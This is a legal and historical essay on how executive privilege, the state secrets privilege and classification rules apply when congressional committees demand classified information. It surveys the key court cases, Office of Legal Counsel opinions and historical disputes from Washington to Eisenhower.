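# Executive privilege and state secrets against congressional demands for classified information

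## What do executive privilege, state secrets and classification mean?

Executive privilege is the power US presidents claim to withhold information from Congress, the courts or the public. The Constitution mentions neither this power nor a congressional power to investigate the executive branch, and each side derives its power from the duties the Constitution gives it. These claims conflict when a committee demands military or intelligence secrets, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on executive privilege against a congressional subpoena. The lack of a ruling matters more than usual in December 2026, because Democrats take control of both chambers in January and plan to investigate an administration that expects to resist.

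Classification, executive privilege and the state secrets privilege are separate things that different people invoke on different legal grounds. Much of the confusion in these disputes comes from treating them as one. A document can be classified Top Secret, for example, without anyone having claimed a privilege over it.

### Congress's power to investigate

The leading case on Congress's side is the Supreme Court's *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). In 1924 the Senate was investigating whether Attorney General Harry Daugherty had neglected to prosecute wrongdoers. A Senate committee ordered his brother Mally, a bank president, to testify and bring the bank's records. When Mally ignored two subpoenas, the Senate had him arrested. A federal district court freed him, ruling that the Senate was really putting the Attorney General on trial, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

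The Court reasoned that a legislature cannot write good laws about conditions it knows nothing of, that people often ignore mere requests, and that what they volunteer may be wrong or incomplete. It concluded that the power to inquire, and to compel answers, is "an essential and appropriate auxiliary to the legislative function." The Senate's resolution had never stated a legislative purpose, but the Court presumed one because Congress regulates the Justice Department by statute and funds it every year. The possibility that the inquiry might expose a crime did not make it invalid. All of this reasoning applies fairly easily to a secret program that runs on appropriated money.

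Congress's power to investigate has limits. In McGrain, the Supreme Court said that neither chamber has a general power to inquire into private affairs, and that a witness may refuse to answer questions that have no bearing on the subject under inquiry. Barenblatt v. United States (1959) added a limit that is more useful to the executive branch. Congress may investigate only where it could legislate or spend, so it may not inquire into matters that belong exclusively to another branch. Much of the constitutional argument is about how much of national security belongs exclusively to the President. McGrain does not address that question, because Mally Daugherty was a private citizen and no President had claimed anything on his behalf.

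A congressional subpoena is a formal order to testify or hand over documents. Both chambers let their committees issue subpoenas, and under McGrain, a Senate committee's subpoena counts as if the Senate itself had issued it. A committee's majority votes for a subpoena, or the chair signs it under authority the committee has delegated. A single member, or the minority party, can normally only request testimony or documents, which is why the change of party control in January also transfers the subpoena power. The Senate is a continuing body and can carry an investigation over from one Congress to the next, but the House starts afresh every two years and has to reissue its subpoenas.

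### What classification does

Classified information is information that the executive branch has marked as damaging to national security if released. The rules come mostly from the President. Franklin Roosevelt issued the first executive order on classification in 1940, and his successors have also set the standards by executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023). The current rules are in Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009.

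Under that order, an official can make the initial decision to classify information only with written authority from the President or the President's delegate. The government must own, produce or control the information, which must also fall into one of eight categories. The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. One category covers "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security." A government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, would easily fit that category. For exceptionally vulnerable information, a few department heads may also set up special access programs, which add controls and keep the number of people with access small.

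Most classified documents get their markings secondhand. Anyone who copies or summarizes classified material must carry over its marking, a process known in the order as derivative classification. Agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. A marking therefore usually shows that an employee followed a guide or a source document, and is very little evidence that a senior official, let alone the President, has considered keeping that page from Congress.

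The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency or to avoid embarrassment. This rule is of limited use to a committee that suspects a violation, because the order creates no right that a party can enforce against the government in court, and challenges from people who already hold the information go to a panel of executive branch officials. The President can change the panel's decisions.

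Congress itself wrote the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created and defined a category called Restricted Data, continuing the strict controls of the wartime Manhattan Project, according to a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. The act's 1954 successor is still in force and takes precedence over Executive Order 13526 by the order's own terms. Under the executive order, information is unclassified unless an official decides to classify it, and significant doubt weighs against classifying it. Restricted Data, however, stays secret until the government determines that publication would pose no "undue risk to the common defense and security," in the words of the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*. A President can replace the executive order alone, but changing the statute takes an act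 of Congress. The Supreme Court has never directly addressed how far Congress could go in writing such rules for other subjects, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Clearances and the need to know

A security clearance is an agency's finding that a person is eligible to see classified information. Under Executive Order 13526, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" the particular information before getting access.

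Members of Congress do not go through this process. By tradition, people who hold offices created by the Constitution are considered trustworthy enough, according to a 2016 Congressional Research Service report quoted by the television station WUSA9. House members must swear an oath not to disclose classified information without the House's authority, but senators do not.

Congressional staff generally need both a clearance and a signed nondisclosure agreement. Each representative or senator may have two cleared personal aides, and senators on certain committees may have a third, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). A representative's personal aides cannot get access to sensitive compartmented information, the category that protects intelligence sources and methods. Committee staff get their clearances through the committee's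 chair. In every case the executive branch investigates the applicant and grants the clearance. ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023) notes that this is awkward because the branch under oversight decides which staff may see the material that oversight requires.

The need-to-know requirement causes more trouble, because someone with a clearance can still fail to meet it. Executive Order 13526 defines it as a determination "within the executive branch" that someone requires specific information for a lawful government function. Congressional rules give that decision to the congressional office concerned, according to *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). But Congress has not held to this position very firmly, since a Senate clearance policy that POGO reprints leaves the agency's determination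 in place.

Congress also limits which of its own members can see classified information. The House intelligence committee can refuse a representative from outside the committee access to its files, or offer only a briefing. For some covert operations, the President may notify only the "Gang of Eight," the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. So even when Congress has been notified, sometimes only eight members know, and they may be unable to tell the committee that is asking.

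### The parts of executive privilege

The Justice Department's accounts of executive privilege come from its Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). The executive branch treats OLC's opinions as binding, but courts and Congress need not follow them. The basic text is OLC's *Congressional Requests for Confidential Executive Branch Information* (1989), which William Barr signed two years before he became Attorney General. Barr listed "at least three" components of the privilege: state secrets, law enforcement and deliberative process. He discussed the President's own conversations under deliberative process, but OLC now treats them as a separate, fourth component.

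The national security component of executive privilege is said to cover military, diplomatic and intelligence secrets. The classic example is from 1796, when George Washington refused to give the House his instructions for negotiating a treaty with Great Britain, citing the need for secrecy in dealing with foreign governments.

The presidential communications privilege covers confidential communications made to inform a President's decisions. Richard Nixon invoked it to withhold his White House tapes. In United States v. Nixon (1974), the Supreme Court accepted that the privilege has a constitutional basis, but held that a criminal trial's specific need for the evidence outweighed it.

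The deliberative process component extends the same idea to advice and debate lower in the executive branch. In 1954 Dwight Eisenhower told his Secretary of Defense to keep the department's employees from testifying to a Senate subcommittee about their internal conversations, reasoning that people who expect publicity will not advise one another candidly. The law enforcement component protects investigative files. Attorney General Robert Jackson relied on it in 1941 when he declined to give a House committee FBI reports on labor unrest in the defense industry.

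A single document can fall under several of these. For example, a memo to the President on the risks of a classified weapon is a presidential communication, and the executive branch would also call it a military secret.

The newest account from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers* (August 10, 2026), is broader. It lists legal advice among the protected categories and concludes that the presidential communications privilege can cover exchanges with people outside government, if the exchange was confidential, concerned official decisions and involved the President or his direct advisers. OLC wrote that courts have recognized this. *OLC's Strange Opinion on Private Advisers* (2026), published in the legal newsletter Executive Functions, called that claim misleading and argued that no judicial decision establishes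 the point. The criticism looks right about the main precedent, In re Sealed Case, a 1997 appeals court ruling. The court protected material that presidential advisers "solicited and received from others," but did not consider whether those others could include private citizens.

Barr called the national security component "state secrets," which is easily confused with the state secrets privilege, a rule of evidence for lawsuits. Elsea and Liu (2022) explain in *The State Secrets Privilege* that judges developed this privilege as common law, most importantly in United States v. Reynolds (1953), and that the head of the department that controls the information claims it in court. Once a judge accepts the claim, the protection is absolute, whereas a sufficient need can overcome the presidential communications privilege.

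### How a dispute unfolds

Most disputes begin with a committee's letter or phone call to an agency. Barr wrote that agencies answer most requests promptly. When the material is sensitive, committee and agency staff negotiate, and the agency may offer redacted copies, a briefing, or a chance for members to read the documents under supervision. Lawyers call this process accommodation, and it settles the large majority of disputes.

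If bargaining fails, the committee issues a subpoena. According to the executive branch, the President does not have to decide whether to assert executive privilege until then. A 1982 memorandum by Ronald Reagan sets out the procedure. An agency that sees a "substantial question of executive privilege" must consult the Attorney General through OLC. The agency head, the Attorney General and the White House Counsel then make recommendations. A cabinet secretary can request a formal assertion, but no one may assert the privilege without the President's specific authorization.

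If the President asserts the privilege and the committee is not satisfied, the committee can vote to hold the official in contempt. The question then goes to the full House or Senate. If that chamber votes for contempt, it can seek a prosecution, sue, or, in theory, send its own officers to arrest the official.

The dispute over Operation Fast and Furious, a botched federal gun-trafficking investigation, went through the whole sequence. A House committee subpoenaed documents about how the Justice Department had responded to its inquiry. Barack Obama asserted executive privilege over them in 2012, and the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt and went to court. A Justice Department legal opinion supported Obama's claim but did not prevent the contempt vote. According to Executive Functions, no opinion from the department's Office of Legal Counsel has ever prevented one.

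This sequence is a matter of custom, and either side can depart from it. A committee can move to contempt without waiting for the President, and a President can let an official stall for months without asserting privilege. OLC maintains that the executive branch is "not necessarily bound by the limits of executive privilege" when it responds to a request that is not a subpoena. The executive branch therefore withholds much information without any claim of privilege.

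An official who tells a public hearing "I can't discuss that, it's classified" has given a reason to move to a closed session. Executive Order 13526 provides for sharing classified information outside the executive branch if the recipients protect it properly. An official who still refuses in the closed session may tell the committee that its members lack a need to know, which is the executive branch's judgment under its own order, or that the President might later want to assert privilege. Neither answer is a formal assertion of privilege. If the head of a secret project refuses to answer, the committee would want to establish early whether the President has personally decided to withhold the information, because until then it is dealing only with an official's refusal.

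The law remains uncertain even after a formal assertion of executive privilege. In December 2014, the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Claims of Executive Privilege* identified four court cases about executive privilege in disputes between Congress and the executive branch. Two had produced decisions on the merits, both from lower courts. In *United States v. Nixon*, the Supreme Court noted that it was not weighing the President's interest in confidentiality against the demands of Congress.

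## Does the Constitution let a President keep national security secrets from Congress?

The Constitution probably lets a President keep some national security secrets from Congress, but the case for an unlimited power is much weaker than executive branch lawyers have sometimes suggested. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question, so each side argues from the Constitution's text, a few of the Court's opinions on other subjects, and its own past practice.

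### The executive branch's argument

Christopher Schroeder, then the acting head of OLC, set out the strongest official version of the argument for presidential control in the Justice Department's *Access to Classified Information* (1996), a memorandum to the CIA. He took the reasoning from a brief the department filed in the Supreme Court in 1989. Schroeder argued that the President could not serve as Commander in Chief, head of the executive branch, and the country's representative in foreign relations without controlling secrets, so he must have "ultimate and unimpeded authority" over how the executive branch collects, keeps and shares national security information. On this view, the President, or an official who answers to him, decides whether a member of Congress may see a secret, just as he would for anyone else.

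Few people would deny that a President needs some secrecy to do these jobs. The dispute is over how much authority follows from that need. On that question, the executive branch relies mainly on two Supreme Court opinions.

The older one is United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp. (1936). Congress had given the President discretion to ban arms sales to warring countries in South America, and the Court upheld that grant. In explaining why, Justice George Sutherland called the President "the sole organ of the federal government in the field of international relations." He added that the President alone negotiates with foreign countries and that Congress is "powerless to invade" the field of negotiation.

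The second opinion, the Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), is closer to the subject because it concerns access to classified information. Thomas Egan was a laborer at a Navy facility in Washington State that serviced Trident nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a security clearance, largely because of his criminal record, and then removed him because his job required one. Justice Harry Blackmun, ruling for the Navy, wrote that the President's authority to classify and control national security information comes primarily from his role as Commander in Chief and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant."

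The Justice Department quoted those words in the brief that Schroeder later drew on, to argue that the President has the power to decide both who is trustworthy enough to see secrets and who has a "need to know" a particular one. Blackmun mentioned neither the need to know nor disclosure to Congress in the passage it quoted.

The CIA lawyer Lawrence Houston, in *Executive Privilege in the Field of Intelligence*, added an argument from history. Under the Continental Congress, which governed before the Constitution, any member could read all the records of the Department of Foreign Affairs, including the secret ones. In 1789 the new Congress placed the department under the President and gave its Secretary custody of the records. Three years later the House asked for papers about a disastrous military expedition. George Washington's cabinet advised him that the House could ask, but he should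 refuse any papers "the disclosure of which would injure the public." Washington claimed this discretion but did not use it, because he decided that these papers would do no such harm and let the House have them.

### What OLC concluded in 1988, 1989 and 1996

OLC addressed the subject in three opinions within eight years, and they differ in how much power they claim for the President.

The first arose when the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency, asked how federal agencies had developed information about Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama, and what part that information had played in US policy. In the Justice Department's *Investigative Authority of the General Accounting Office* (1988), Douglas Kmiec of OLC advised the National Security Council that it had no obligation to cooperate. He gave two statutory reasons. The GAO could evaluate only programs carried out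 "under existing law," which he read as excluding foreign policy that the President makes under his own constitutional powers. And a 1980 law, in his view, made the intelligence committees Congress's only channel for intelligence.

Kmiec therefore did not have to decide whether the Constitution allowed a refusal, but he offered some guidance. He called national security the strongest interest a President can assert. He also wrote that a claim of executive privilege "is not absolute," and that the executive branch must satisfy Congress's requests as fully as it can without harmful disclosures. This is a qualified power. His second statutory reason is also awkward for anyone who thinks that Congress cannot legislate about access to secrets, since he treated an act of Congress as settling who gets intelligence. (A President will naturally find it easier to accept a law that narrows Congress's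 access than one that widens it.)

William Barr's 1989 Office of Legal Counsel opinion on congressional requests in general also describes a qualified power. Barr wrote little about military secrets, because most of the recent disputes had been over internal deliberations. He mainly put a heavy burden on Congress. Each branch has to explain its needs to the other, he wrote, and a committee has to identify specific legislative decisions that it cannot responsibly make without the material. He took this test from a 1974 appeals court decision about the Watergate tapes, which required evidence to be "demonstrably critical to the responsible fulfillment of the Committee's functions." Quoting an earlier Attorney General, Barr added that Congress's interest is "considerably weaker" in general oversight than when it is considering a particular bill. An investigation into a program that Congress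 knows almost nothing about would have trouble meeting that standard, because the committee would not know enough to draft a bill first.

Schroeder's 1996 memorandum contains the absolute language, but he was answering a narrower question. Richard Nuccio, a State Department official, had disclosed classified information to a member of Congress, and a CIA panel was considering whether he should keep his access to intelligence secrets. The panel asked whether an employee with a clearance could decide for himself that a member needed to know something. Schroeder answered "most assuredly 'no.'" He wrote that the need-to-know requirement applies to members too, and that each agency decides through its established channels whether they meet it.

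Two laws seemed to support disclosure to Congress. One forbids anyone to interfere with federal employees' right to give Congress information. The other, which Congress had renewed every year since 1987, barred spending on nondisclosure agreements that did not acknowledge that right. Schroeder concluded that neither law lets an employee give Congress classified information without permission, and that both would be unconstitutional if they did.

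So the memorandum is about who inside the executive branch may release a secret. Schroeder did not consider whether the President could refuse a committee's subpoena. Someone could agree that junior officials should not make these decisions alone and still think that the President sometimes has to comply. The reasoning also lacks support from the courts. A district judge accepted a version of it in 1988 and struck down the spending law, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 1989. The Court told the judge not to rule on the "relative constitutional authority of Congress and the Executive Branch" unless he had to, and he then decided the case on other grounds.

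### Congress's argument

The argument for Congress starts from Article I of the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war, raise and support armies, make rules for the armed forces and control spending. Congress also writes the laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out every other federal power, including the President's. The Supreme Court held in McGrain that the power to legislate includes the power to investigate. The Constitution's text makes no exception for military subjects, on which Congress's powers are unusually explicit.

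The political scientist Louis Fisher (2008), in *Congressional Access to National Security Information*, responded to Schroeder's argument from three presidential roles. He argued that the framers made the President Commander in Chief largely to keep the military under civilian control, and that they divided that control between the President and Congress. As head of the executive branch, the President has a duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, but Congress writes those laws and creates the agencies. Fisher quoted an 1854 opinion in which Attorney General Caleb Cushing told department heads that Congress "may at all times call on them for information or explanation." He regarded the third role, as "sole organ" in foreign affairs, as a misreading of history.

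Congress has also been legislating about secrecy since its first years. In 1790, and again in 1793, it let the President keep certain spending on foreign relations out of the public accounts. When the House asked James Polk in 1846 to account for secret spending under an earlier administration, he refused. Houston reported that Polk based his refusal on those statutes. Because he relied on the law, his refusal does not show that a President can keep a secret against the law, although executive branch lawyers count it as a precedent for their side. Later secrecy laws include the Atomic Energy Act, the National Security Act of 1947, which made the head of the CIA responsible for protecting intelligence sources, and a 1949 act that exempted the agency from disclosing its organization and staff numbers.

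The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, is a more direct example. Fisher (2004), in *The Politics of Executive Privilege*, pointed out that the act lets agencies withhold properly classified documents from the public but provides that its exemptions are not "authority to withhold information from Congress." Fisher also cited Richard Nixon, who had investigated Soviet espionage as a young congressman. Even Nixon argued, during Watergate, that Congress had a far stronger claim to the executive branch's cooperation in an espionage case than in one about politics.

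The legal historian Raoul Berger went further than Fisher. In *Executive Privilege: A Constitutional Myth* (1974), he argued that the framers had given Congress the investigative powers of the British Parliament and made no exception for executive secrets, so the privilege had no constitutional basis. The Supreme Court rejected the broadest form of this view that same year in *United States v. Nixon*, which found a constitutional basis for the privilege. Berger's argument is now tenable only as the narrower claim that the privilege does not apply against Congress, a question the Court left open. The political scientist Mark Rozell, who began his work on the subject as a reply to Berger, defends the privilege for certain national security needs and for White House deliberations when secrecy serves the public interest.

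### How much Curtiss-Wright and Egan prove

Sutherland took the phrase "sole organ" from a speech that John Marshall made as a congressman in 1800. Some members of the House thought President John Adams deserved impeachment or censure for handing over to England a man charged with murder. Marshall replied that Adams was carrying out an extradition treaty. According to Fisher, Marshall was therefore calling the President the sole organ for carrying out a policy that the President and the Senate had already made together. That reading fits Marshall's 1804 ruling, as Chief Justice, that a statute about seizing foreign ships prevailed over a conflicting presidential order.

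Curtiss-Wright itself concerned a power that Congress had given the President. Justice Robert Jackson noted in 1952 that much of Sutherland's opinion went beyond what the case required. He thought it showed at most that a President might act abroad without Congress's authority, but not against an act of Congress.

The full Court came close to adopting Jackson's view in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). A statute allowed Americans born in Jerusalem to have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace on their passports, although the President's policy was to take no position on who was sovereign there. The Secretary of State quoted *Curtiss-Wright* and claimed "the bulk of foreign-affairs powers" for the President. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the Court "declines to acknowledge that unbounded power" and explained that *Curtiss-Wright* had been about delegation. The Court added that the executive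 branch "is not free from the ordinary controls and checks of Congress" in foreign affairs.

The President still won the case, six to three. The Court struck down the statute because it held that only the President can recognize foreign governments. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in dissent that the Court had never before accepted a President's direct defiance of an act of Congress in foreign affairs. Kennedy based his decision partly on the President's capacity for secrecy, mentioning the "delicate and often secret diplomatic contacts" that can come before recognition. The Congressional Research Service's *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) warned that this reasoning could help the executive branch in later disputes, and *Zivotofsky v. Kerry and the Balance of Power* found that the opinion as a whole suggests Sutherland's language still has influence. Both points seem fair, but after *Zivotofsky*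 a President's lawyers cannot cite "sole organ" as if it settled a dispute with Congress.

Egan has a different weakness, which is that it did not concern what Congress could see. Blackmun described the issue as the "narrow question" of whether a statute let the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, review the substance of the Navy's decision about a security clearance. Both the Navy and the board belong to the executive branch. The Justice Department had told the Court that the case depended on what Congress intended. Egan's lawyer, William Nold, complained at oral argument that the government was obscuring the statute with a "cloud called national security."

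Blackmun wrote that courts are reluctant to interfere in military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise," a qualification that people who quote him often drop. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2009), Fisher reviewed more than 180 court decisions that discuss Egan and concluded that people have often misrepresented the case. Fisher's reading is a little generous to Congress, because Blackmun was describing when judges will review an executive decision. Blackmun did not say whether Congress could override the President on secrets.

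The executive branch's argument is weakest where it moves from a power the President has on his own to a power that nobody can limit. Blackmun's phrase "quite apart from any explicit congressional grant" means that a President can run a classification system without a law from Congress, but it does not follow that he can disregard a law Congress passes.

The Court analyzes such conflicts using a framework from Jackson's 1952 opinion. A President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action and uncertain when Congress has been silent. When he acts against Congress's will, he can prevail only if the Constitution gives the power to him alone. Recognition of foreign governments met that test partly because Congress has no power to open diplomatic relations. Control over military secrets would be much less likely to meet it, because Congress has powers over the armed forces and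 has passed laws on secrecy for two centuries.

### The gap in Congress's argument

Jackson's framework gives weaker support to a committee's subpoena than to a law passed by Congress. A law needs the agreement of both chambers and either the President's signature or a veto override. A committee can issue a subpoena with the votes of one party in one chamber. Congress can argue that, under McGrain, the committee acts with its chamber's authority, but it is far from clear that a court would treat one committee's demand as the will of Congress.

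Existing statutes fill part of this gap. The intelligence oversight law that Kmiec discussed requires agencies to inform the intelligence committees about their activities, so those committees can cite a requirement enacted by Congress as a whole. A science or armed services committee seeking the same material would have to answer Kmiec's argument that the law provides for sharing intelligence only with the intelligence committees.

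Congress's supporters also tend to conclude too quickly that because Congress needs information, it is entitled to a particular document. Fisher shows convincingly that the framers divided the war powers, but a reader can accept this and still think that a President may withhold a spy's name, or the date of a planned raid, from a committee studying the defense budget. In 1792, Washington's cabinet accepted that the House could investigate but thought that the President should withhold some papers.

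### How officials came to withhold without a claim of privilege

In practice, the executive branch rarely has to defend its constitutional position. Jonathan Shaub, who had worked on oversight disputes as a lawyer at OLC, reported in *The Executive's Privilege* (2020) that no President since Watergate had formally asserted executive privilege over military or national security information, apart from a few assertions about diplomacy. He argued that a series of separate opinions had gradually made formal assertions almost unnecessary.

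The rule that only the President can assert executive privilege began as a restraint on officials. John Kennedy promised Congress in 1962 that nobody else would invoke it. Ronald Reagan's 1982 memorandum required officials to consider the harm that disclosing particular information could do, and to raise the question of privilege only when disclosure might significantly impair national security or another executive function.

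Shaub traced the change to the claim, which Schroeder had adopted in 1996, that the President controls all national security information. In 1998 Randolph Moss of OLC used similar reasoning to tell Congress that it could not constitutionally let intelligence employees take classified information directly to its members. In 2004 Jack Goldsmith, then the head of OLC, extended the principle from classified information to everything that executive privilege might cover, including ordinary internal deliberations. By 2019 OLC was using the principle to advise officials that they could ignore a deposition subpoena if the committee would not let a government lawyer attend. The August 2026 opinion on private advisers continues the trend.

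Officials used to ask whether releasing a document would do harm. Now, on Shaub's account, they ask only whether it belongs to one of the protected categories. If it does, they withhold it to preserve the President's chance to assert privilege later. Shaub called this "prophylactic" executive privilege because its purpose is to protect the privilege itself. The odd legal result is that Congress can, at least in theory, overcome a formal assertion of privilege by showing enough need, but no amount of need overcomes the prophylactic kind.

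Presidents have added other precautions. OLC maintains that Congress cannot make a President's senior advisers testify at all. A President can also make a "protective" assertion over a whole collection of documents while his lawyers review them. Bill Clinton first did this in 1996 and made a formal claim over selected documents within weeks. Donald Trump made two protective assertions in 2019, one of them over the files of Special Counsel Robert Mueller's investigation, and never made a final decision on most of the documents. A 1984 OLC opinion opposes prosecuting officials who withhold information on a President's orders, which makes it safer for them to refuse.

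The practice has a serious defense, much of which Shaub presented himself. Committees often demand "all documents and communications" on a subject, sometimes more for political ammunition than for help in writing laws. If the President had to respond to every such demand at once by either disclosing the material or making a formal claim, he would probably make many more formal claims, and both sides would harden their positions before trying to bargain.

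The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in Cheney v. United States District Court (2004). Two private groups had sued over an energy policy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, and a lower court required the White House to assert privilege document by document against a very broad request. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying that executive privilege is "not to be lightly invoked" and that invoking it puts the branches on a "collision course."

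This seems a good argument for delay at the start of a dispute but a poor one for indefinite delay. In Cheney, the Court was protecting the White House from private litigants who had not yet shown that their requests were proper. Congress would answer that a valid subpoena on a subject it can legislate about shows that its request is proper. Narrowing the request doesn't necessarily help a committee. Shaub described how officials answer a broad request by saying they need time to review the documents, and a narrow one by saying the committee doesn't need those particular documents. The second answer is especially hard to rebut when the material is classified, because the committee usually cannot know what the documents contain.

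### Treating both powers as real

A middle position, between Berger's view and Schroeder's language, is that both branches have constitutional powers and someone has to weigh them in each case. It has support on both sides. Kmiec and Barr adopted it for the executive branch, citing United States v. AT&T (1977), in which an appeals court told the branches to seek an accommodation over national security wiretaps. It fits Zivotofsky, which left the President one exclusive power and Congress a large share of the rest. It also explains the 1792 cabinet advice better than either extreme.

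Shaub proposed a stricter version, in which the President would have a limited immunity from Congress's demands rather than a general power to control information. To use it, the President would have to state publicly that disclosing specific information to Congress would cause a concrete, identifiable harm. An official's worry that something might turn out to be privileged would not be enough. The President could still protect a real secret but would have to answer for the decision. No court has adopted the proposal, and a President could exaggerate the harm.

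The problem with balancing is that each branch wants to do the weighing itself. When OLC does it, the President wins. According to Shaub, every formal assertion of privilege has come with a finding that the committee did not need the material badly enough. A committee would just as predictably decide in its own favor.

Kmiec's 1988 opinion gives some idea of what a neutral judge might consider. He thought Congress had a substantial interest in the AT&T dispute because the wiretaps affected the rights of Americans, and he expected a court to weigh secrets about the conduct of foreign relations differently. On that reasoning, a committee investigating a secret AI project would have a stronger claim to information about the project's possible effects on people in the United States than to its findings about foreign rivals.

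## What happened when past Congresses demanded secrets?

Congress has usually received part of the secret information it demanded, late and on the executive branch's terms. Presidents have seldom had to assert executive privilege formally to get that result. The seven disputes below, from 1792 to 2026, are famous, so they are a better guide to how these fights go than to how often agencies refuse.

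Outright refusals are rare. The Defense Department told a Senate subcommittee that it had received about 300,000 requests from Congress between May 1954 and May 1957, and that it knew of only 13 it had formally denied. The Office of Legal Counsel's *History of Refusals by Executive Branch Officials to Provide Information* (1983) repeats the figure, with the caution that the department kept no special record of denials and might have missed some. Most of those requests were presumably routine, and a department can hold information back without formally denying a request.

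### George Washington's two precedents

The 1983 history was a sequel to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC)'s *History of Refusals by Executive Branch Officials to Provide Information* (1982). Theodore Olson, then the head of OLC, sent the earlier history to the Attorney General on December 14, 1982, two days before the House held the head of the Environmental Protection Agency in contempt for withholding documents as Ronald Reagan had ordered. Olson wanted to show that Presidents had personally refused Congress before, "though infrequent[ly]," and he started with George Washington.

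In late 1791 a confederation of Native American nations destroyed an army under General Arthur St. Clair, killing more than 600 soldiers. The House set up a committee on March 27, 1792, to investigate the defeat, and the committee asked for the papers on the campaign. Washington's cabinet advised him that he could withhold papers whose release would do harm. It also objected to how the committee had asked. The cabinet thought the President alone controlled a department head's papers, so the House itself should address its request to him.

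Secretary of State Thomas Jefferson met with committee members individually to win them over. On April 4 the House passed a new resolution asking Washington for papers "of a public nature." The cabinet had found nothing in the files that needed protecting, and Washington released them. The committee reported in May and largely cleared St. Clair. Congress got the papers it wanted within weeks, and the President got a procedure that sent requests through him, with wording that left him some room to withhold papers.

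The House had to vote money to carry out the Jay Treaty with Great Britain, and on March 24, 1796, it asked President Washington for his instructions to the negotiator, John Jay, and the related correspondence. Washington refused within a week. He argued that negotiations depend on secrecy, even after they end, and that the Constitution gives the House no part in making treaties. He added that an impeachment would be a different matter, but the House had not said it was considering one.

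The House debated this for a month. It passed two resolutions, one claiming the right to decide whether carrying out a treaty was wise and the other denying that it had to explain its requests for information. Then it approved the money without receiving the papers.

Washington is the only President in the seven disputes who refused openly and conceded nothing. But his refusal is a weaker precedent for secrecy than it looks, because he had already given the Senate "all the papers affecting the negotiation." At most, he settled which chamber sees treaty papers. A speech by James Madison, who was on the other side of the debate, is better evidence for the executive branch. Madison disagreed with parts of Washington's message, but he told the House that a President could withhold information too sensitive to disclose at the time. If Washington had simply said these papers were too sensitive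 to disclose then, Madison would have been "little disposed to criticize it."

### How lawyers read the early record

Many of the other refusals on Olson's list were partial. In 1798 John Adams sent Congress his envoys' dispatches from France but left out some names and a few descriptions of people, which may be the first redactions on the list. Andrew Jackson told the House in January 1835 that he could not discuss the dispute with Britain over the northeastern border, then gave the information to the Senate in its next session.

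Critics have objected that many of these episodes were hardly refusals. In 1807 the House asked Jefferson for what he knew about Aaron Burr's alleged conspiracy but let him leave out anything he thought should stay secret in the public interest. Jefferson described Burr's activities but withheld the names of most of the other suspects. Raoul Berger argued that Jefferson was only using the exception the House had offered him. Archibald Cox, the first Watergate special prosecutor, thought that no refusal counts as executive privilege if Congress authorized it in advance.

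Olson replied that the House may have written such exceptions because it recognized the privilege. He also quoted a letter about Burr's criminal prosecution in which Jefferson reserved the right to decide, "independently of all other authority," which of his papers to release. Abraham Sofaer, a law professor who became a federal judge, took a position between the two. By his account, Presidents from Washington to Jackson left a lot of sensitive material out of what they volunteered to Congress, which often asked for it and usually got it. He saw the exceptions as signs of "legislative deference and trust."

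Sofaer's reading fits the episodes best. When an early House wrote an exception into its request, it plainly expected the President to withhold some information, but this does not show what a President would have done if the House had insisted on everything.

A different criticism concerns how such lists are used. Berman (2021), in *Weaponizing the Office of Legal Counsel*, argued that OLC's opinions make a refusal less politically damaging, because officials can say they are obeying existing law and following past practice. Olson's history is well suited to that purpose because it covers 190 years of refusals and almost none of the compliance around them. He said openly that he had not tried to cover the "countless examples of full disclosure." Berman did not claim that an OLC opinion decides the outcome, and several of the disputes below support her on that.

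The histories also contain material that Congress could use. In a footnote to the 1983 volume, the Office of Legal Counsel wrote that unless the President formally invokes the privilege, officials "are obliged to comply" with congressional requests in a manner consistent with their duty to execute the law. Jonathan Shaub described a later practice that is hard to reconcile with that footnote, in which officials withhold documents merely because the President might one day claim privilege over them.

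In the late 1950s the agency that ran foreign aid kept refusing to show Congress its evaluations of individual countries. Congress responded with laws, passed between 1959 and 1961, that let the agency withhold a report only if the President certified that he had forbidden its release and gave his reason. Dwight Eisenhower signed certifications on three occasions, covering Vietnam, Iran, Thailand and several South American countries. The Kennedy administration apparently then gave the reports to the Comptroller General, Congress's auditor.

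The case closest to a secret technology program is from January 1958, three months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Senator Lyndon Johnson was investigating the US satellite and missile programs and asked for two reports by expert panels. Eisenhower refused because he had promised the panels confidentiality and because the reports belonged to the National Security Council, whose documents he said had never gone to Congress.

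Congress has sometimes backed officials who refused to answer its questions. In 1951, General Omar Bradley would not tell two Senate committees what he and President Harry Truman had said to each other about firing General Douglas MacArthur, and the senators voted 18 to 8 to uphold his refusal.

### The State Department loyalty files

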